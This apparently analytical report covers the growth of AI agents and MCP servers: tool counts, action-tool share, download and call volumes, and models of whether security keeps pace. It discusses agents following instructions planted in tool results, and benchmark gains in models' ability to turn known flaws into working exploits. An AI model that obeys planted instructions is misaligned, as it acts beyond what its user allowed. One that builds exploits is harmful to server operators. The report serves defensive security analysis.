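The Remote Labor Index, which is closer to ordinary work, gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a 41.3% success rate for that model, compared with 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The score can't keep growing at the rate of this sixteenfold rise, because two more doublings would take it past 100%.

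Neither test measures whether an agent does only what its user allowed. This matters more in longer tasks, because they usually involve more tool calls. Suppose one call in 10,000 returns a planted instruction that the model follows. The agent would then follow at least one planted instruction in 0.2% of tasks with 20 calls and 18% of tasks with 2,000 calls.

### Access

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) provides the main evidence on access. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected public Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers from GitHub and Smithery. A language model helped cut 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers by discarding documentation and unrelated code. These servers offered 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026. The number of tools grew 36-fold in 13 months, from about 4,888 in January 2025.

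The model also sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. Fourteen people each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's classifications for 81% of them.

Action tools rose from 27% of use to 65% in sixteen months. Stein measured use by downloads from the package stores npm and PyPI, and could match downloads to only 3,854 of the servers. Each download counts as one use of every tool on the server, so a download of a file server with one tool that reads and three that write adds one perception use and three action uses, even if the agent only ever reads. The data leave out remote servers that need no download and the ready-made connections in chat applications. The 65% therefore describes what developers install, and the share of actual calls that change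 something could be quite different.

The shift toward action tools came mainly from what people chose to install, especially tools for controlling a browser or a whole computer. Only 36% of the tools developers wrote in the sample are action tools. The action share rose even more among servers from registered companies, from 21% to 71%, so hobby projects don't explain the shift.

Tools that can work almost anywhere, such as a browser, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. They are hard to control with permissions based on tool names and labels. A host can set a sensible rule for `cancel_event`, but a tool that clicks a mouse might open a news page or buy a plane ticket. Stein suggests basing permission on the context of the call and requiring a person to authenticate consequential actions such as large payments.

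The number of servers that can make payments rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, about the same rate of growth as for tools in general. Software development still accounts for 90% of server downloads.

AI also helps build the servers. The share of new servers with signs of AI help in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein looked for traces such as a coding agent named as co-author, a coding agent's settings file, or changes made from a known AI account. One trace was enough for a server to count, so the figure doesn't show how much of the code AI wrote. It also misses help that left no trace, and some of the rise may come from coding agents leaving traces more often.

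### Volume

*Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that MCP's official software kits had more than 700 million downloads in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million in November 2025. Growth may have slowed during the year. Anthropic reported more than 400 million monthly downloads in July, after a fourfold rise since the start of the year. Together, these figures imply that monthly downloads doubled about every three months until July and about every five months afterwards. The figures are rounded and include repeat and automated downloads.

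Counts of tool calls are better evidence of use, but only a few companies publish them. By August, ChatGPT users were making 98 times as many MCP calls as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). OpenAI was expanding ChatGPT's support for MCP during those months, and the January level may have been very low. At Neon, a database company, calls to its MCP server have grown about 14% a week since August (*Neon's Agents Pick MCP Over the CLI*, 2026). Companies with flat or falling use have less reason to publish their figures.

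The number of servers is harder to establish, because published counts cover different things:

| Count | Date | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 19,388 | February 2026 | Servers on GitHub and Smithery with clearly described tools (Stein) |
| 148,919 | June 2026 | GitHub repositories that match MCP search terms (Chidambaram and colleagues) |
| 33,319 | June 2026 | Those repositories that pass checks for code and activity (Chidambaram and colleagues) |
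| 21,643 | August 2026 | Servers in the official registry (Kraishan) |
| 72,606 | August 2026 | Version records of those servers (Kraishan) |
| 78,140 | December 2026 | Listings almost entirely from the official registry, without duplicates (AgentMarketIndex) |

The registry grew 3.6-fold in about four months, from 21,643 servers in August to the 78,140 listings that AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* counted on 5 December. Some of these servers are older than their listings, since in February the registry was only about a tenth the size of Smithery's, according to Stein. Dividing the second row by the first gives almost eightfold growth, which is too high because the second row includes any project that mentions MCP in the right words. Comparing the registry's version records in August with its listings in December gives only 8%, which is too low because the August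 figure counts versions rather than servers.

Anthropic listed more than 950 servers in Claude's directory in July, and *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026) reports more than 10,000 connectors available for Claude in November. The difference is not a reliable measure of growth, because the second figure may include connectors outside the directory.

Chidambaram and colleagues found that the number of new repositories peaked at 4,026 in March 2026 and then fell by about 15% a month. This decline may be misleading, because a repository was counted only once it had three stars, three contributors or 50 commits (saved changes), and the newest ones had had little time to reach any of these.

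If something grows by a factor *F* in *m* months, it doubles every *m* × ln 2 / ln *F* months:

| What grew | Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tools | January 2025 to February 2026 | 36-fold | 2.5 months |
| Software kit downloads | November 2025 to November 2026 | 7.8-fold | 4 months |
| Servers in the official registry | August to December 2026 | 3.6-fold | About 2 months |
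| MCP calls by ChatGPT users | January to August 2026 | 98-fold | 1 month |
| Calls to Neon's server | Since August 2026 | 14% a week | 5 weeks |

Most servers in the registry add little to the total risk. AgentMarketIndex could measure installs for 24,806 listings, and ten of them accounted for 65% of the installs.

### When does security keep pace?

Suppose the number of servers doubles every *T* months and the unprotected share halves every *H* months. Starting from *N* servers with an unprotected share *u*, the number of unprotected servers after *t* months is

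*N* × *u* × 2^(*t*/*T* − *t*/*H*).

This number falls if *H* is shorter than *T* and stays the same if the two are equal. If *H* is longer, the number grows even though the share is falling.

For example, assume 20,000 servers, of which 40% (8,000) lack a sign-in they need, and assume that the total doubles every six months. After a year there are 80,000 servers:

| Unprotected share halves every | Share after a year | Unprotected servers after a year |
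|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 20% | 16,000 |
| 6 months | 10% | 8,000 |
| 4 months | 5% | 4,000 |

In the first row, a report that the unprotected share had halved would be true, but attackers would have twice as many targets.

The registry is doubling about every two months, so the unprotected share would have to halve in less than two months for the number of unprotected servers to fall. Nobody has measured this halving time, *H*, for any MCP security practice. Existing servers may need 10 to 25 months to get halfway through adopting the new protocol, but that estimate covers only a fixed group of old servers, whereas *H* also covers new ones.

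### Repairing old servers or protecting new ones

In the example, 60,000 of the 80,000 servers at the end of the year are new. If nobody repairs the old servers and 40% of new ones are also unprotected, the total reaches 32,000. It can be reduced in two ways:

| What changes during the year | Old servers unprotected | New servers unprotected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8,000 | 24,000 | 32,000 |
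| Developers repair half the old servers | 4,000 | 24,000 | 28,000 |
| Safer defaults leave only 5% of new servers unprotected | 8,000 | 3,000 | 11,000 |
| Both | 4,000 | 3,000 | 7,000 |

The safer default prevents 21,000 unprotected servers, while repairing every old server would remove only 8,000. The advantage grows with time, because after *n* doublings there are 2ⁿ − 1 new servers for every old one. Repairs would matter more if growth slowed.

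Defaults also decide where the unprotected share settles in the long run. Let *g* be the monthly growth rate (ln 2 / *T*), *r* the fraction of unprotected servers that developers repair each month, and *p* the unprotected share among new servers. Each month adds *pgN* unprotected servers, and repairs remove *ruN*. The share *u* stays constant when unprotected servers grow as fast as all servers, so *pgN* − *ruN* = *guN*, which gives

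*u* = *pg* / (*g* + *r*).

If the number of servers doubles every six months, *g* is about 0.116. If developers repaired 6.4% of unprotected servers a month, the unprotected share of all servers would settle at about 64% of *p*. That is roughly a quarter of all servers if 40% of new ones are unprotected, and 3% if 5% are. In both cases, the number of unprotected servers would then double every six months, along with the total. That number can fall permanently only if *p* also keeps falling.

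Stein's data suggest that Claude Code is one place to change the defaults. It left traces in 69% of the servers built with AI help. If that share also held in February 2026, Claude Code helped build about 43% of that month's new servers. If it added sign-in and accurate tool labels by default, many developers who never read security advice would publish safer servers, but an unsafe default would spread just as widely.

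The example treats all servers as equally important, which gives new ones too much weight. A ten-year-old company's customer database is a more valuable target than a test server published yesterday. Ten listings account for most measured installs, so fixing a serious flaw in one of them could protect more people than a safer default in thousands of new servers that hardly anyone installs.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

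More capable models help attackers exploit flaws. OpenAI tested how well GPT-6 Astra, without its usual safeguards, could turn known flaws into working attacks. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, it scored 42.4%, up from 30.3%, while producing much less text. Some of the flaws may have appeared in its training data, so OpenAI also built a test using flaws from the previous three months.

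Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model scored 89.6% on a related test, CVE Rediscovery, up from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. The test is named after CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. The company reserves the most advanced of these abilities for security teams it has approved, and the public version sends many cybersecurity requests to less capable models.

AI models' ability to exploit known flaws makes slow updates more dangerous. Attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw it corrects. Suppose an attacker builds a working attack 30 days after the fix is published, and a server's operator installs the fix after 40 days. The server is exposed to that attack for 10 days. If a model cuts the attacker's work to one day, the exposure rises to 39 days.

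Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws first, but each installation stays vulnerable until a maintainer confirms the flaw, writes a fix and releases it, and the operator installs the new version. If models reported 100 real flaws a month and maintainers fixed 60, the backlog would grow by 480 in a year. Models that also write and test fixes could shrink the backlog for software with active maintainers, but not for abandoned MCP servers, which have nobody to accept the fixes.

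Some developers are paying more attention to security. Chidambaram and colleagues used a language model to classify MCP repositories by purpose. Those concerned with the security or privacy of MCP itself made up 0.8% of repositories created before 2026 and 2.0% of those created in the first half of 2026. Classification errors could affect shares this small, and the newest repositories are undercounted.

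Machine-checked proofs could rule out some flaws. A person states a property, such as "the server never cancels an event for a token issued to another server", in a formal language. A model writes a proof that the code has this property, and a small, separate program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the model. The proof covers every possible token, including those that nobody thought to test. Experts used to spend a lot of time on such proofs, and Anthropic lists formalizing mathematical proofs among the tasks that Fable 5.2 makes more efficient.

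A proof of this kind could have revealed the missing audience check in MCP's TypeScript SDK if someone had specified that property. It would not protect servers still running the old code. It also can't determine whether an agent should follow an instruction in a calendar invitation, because nobody has a formal definition of what the user wanted.
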